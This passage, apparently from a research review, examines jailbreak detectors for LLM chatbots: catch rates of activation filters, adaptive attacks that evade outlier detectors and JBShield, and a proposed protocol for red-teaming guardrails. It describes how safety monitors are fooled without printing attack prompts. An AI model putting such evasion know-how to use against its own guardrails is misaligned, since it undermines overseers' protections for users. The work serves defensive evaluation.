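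On Llama 3, MTK also caught more of the difficult family after Tehabsim and colleagues substituted examples of it for some of the harmful prompts that MTK uses for comparison. The catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On the chatbot Mistral, the change lowered the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the difficult family. An attacker could respond by going back to the older jailbreaks.

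Catching many attacks is also less useful if they would have failed anyway. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that reads a chatbot's attention patterns before it answers. They wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 27% of the wrapped requests, compared with 5% of the plain versions. With the jailbreaks added, the filter's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 93.6% to 80.3%.

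They set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% and got 5.7% in practice:

| Wrapped requests | Number | Stopped by the filter | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed anyway | 73 | 31 | 42.5% |
| Would have succeeded | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |

The filter reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, or by about 15%, so its overall catch rate of 35% greatly overstates the protection it gave. A likely explanation is that the chatbot tends to refuse requests that it internally represents as harmful, and the filter looks for much the same signal, so it often catches requests the chatbot would have refused anyway.

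The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 27 successes, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 45 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found the same reversal with other chatbots and jailbreaks. They also found that the chatbot's internal signals contained the missing information, since a classifier trained on which attacks had succeeded separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 93.0%. Developers can't train such a classifier for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

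### Text detectors under adaptive attack

Two studies tested outlier detectors for text against adaptive attacks and got very different results. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from safe text alone. The detector groups safe examples by the internal features they activate, then measures how far a new example lies from the centre of the nearest group.

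On Llama 3, the detector had an AUROC of 93.7% and caught 45.7% of unsafe examples with false alarms limited to 5%. Its AUROC was 71.2% in a separate test that included harmless text from two unfamiliar collections, though nobody had chosen that text to mislead the detector.

The adaptive attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama 3 and on 47 of 50 with a smaller model. The detector flagged none of them. With 50 requests per model, its true detection rate could be as high as about 6%, which would be little help. The attack adapted only to the chatbot's refusals, not to the detector, so Chen and colleagues expect an attacker who also adapted to the detector to do at least as well. They claim only that their method detects new attacks that don't adapt.

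The detector reads the chatbot's internal state at the end of its answer, so this failure also suggests that an attacker who disguises a request can avoid detection even when the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) obtained a better result with a detector that applies Mahalanobis distance to 15 measurements of how strongly a chatbot is inclined to refuse. The best attack they found succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation, even though the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. They suggest that overcoming the chatbot's refusals tends to disturb the measurements that the attacker needs to keep looking normal.

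If that 7% applied independently to each new attempt, ten attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. The figure also comes from the detector's own designers and covers only the attacks tried so far, so a new attack could succeed more often. The same paper shows this happening to JBShield, an earlier defence. JBShield had let through no attacks in some of its developers' tests, including attacks modified to weaken one of the signals it relies on, but Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack succeeded against it 46.2% of the time on average.

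A successful attack can be used to retrain the detector, but only once somebody finds it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that guardrails which store past attacks generalise weakly to variants of them. It also criticises a system that uses a second classifier to find the guardrail's gaps, since an attack that both miss is never found. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks that get past both.

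### The test that nobody has published

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on a text classifier whose rejection class was trained on boundary outliers. RODEO attacked such a rejection class, but on images. Chen and colleagues and Derya and Sunar attacked text detectors that use no generated outliers. Abbas and colleagues trained a rejection class on generated text but tested it only on fixed collections. *DROID* (2025) describes another suitable candidate for such an attack, a classifier that identifies what a dialogue system's user wants and rejects out-of-scope requests. It trains on real text from other domains and artificial outliers in feature space.

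Boundary outliers might make evasion harder by helping the detector reject requests just outside the known classes. A harmful request gets through only if the guardrail labels it safe, so an attacker gains nothing by making it resemble a different harm category. The useful outliers are therefore those just outside the safe class. These are also the most likely to cause false alarms, because unusual but acceptable requests lie in the same area.

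A convincing test would train the same guardrail without outliers, with random noise as outliers, and with boundary outliers. As the AROS ablation showed, the noise version is needed to tell whether it matters where the outliers are placed. The test would leave the same harm categories out of training for all three versions and set each version's threshold on ordinary user requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

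People who had no part in building the guardrail would then try to get requests from the missing categories past it, with a fixed number of attempts and a stated amount of knowledge about how it works. An attempt should count as a success only if the request keeps its harmful aim and the chatbot gives a useful answer. Otherwise, rewordings that pass because they have become harmless would count as successes. The researchers should also reword acceptable requests in the same ways, to check that the guardrail isn't rejecting requests just for their unusual language.

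The main result should be the share of harmful aims achieved after one, ten and 60 attempts, reported separately for each category. This would measure the effect of repeated attempts without assuming that attempts are independent. Even if every attempt failed, the test would need about 300 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% succeed, and that result would apply only to attackers no more skilled than those in the test.
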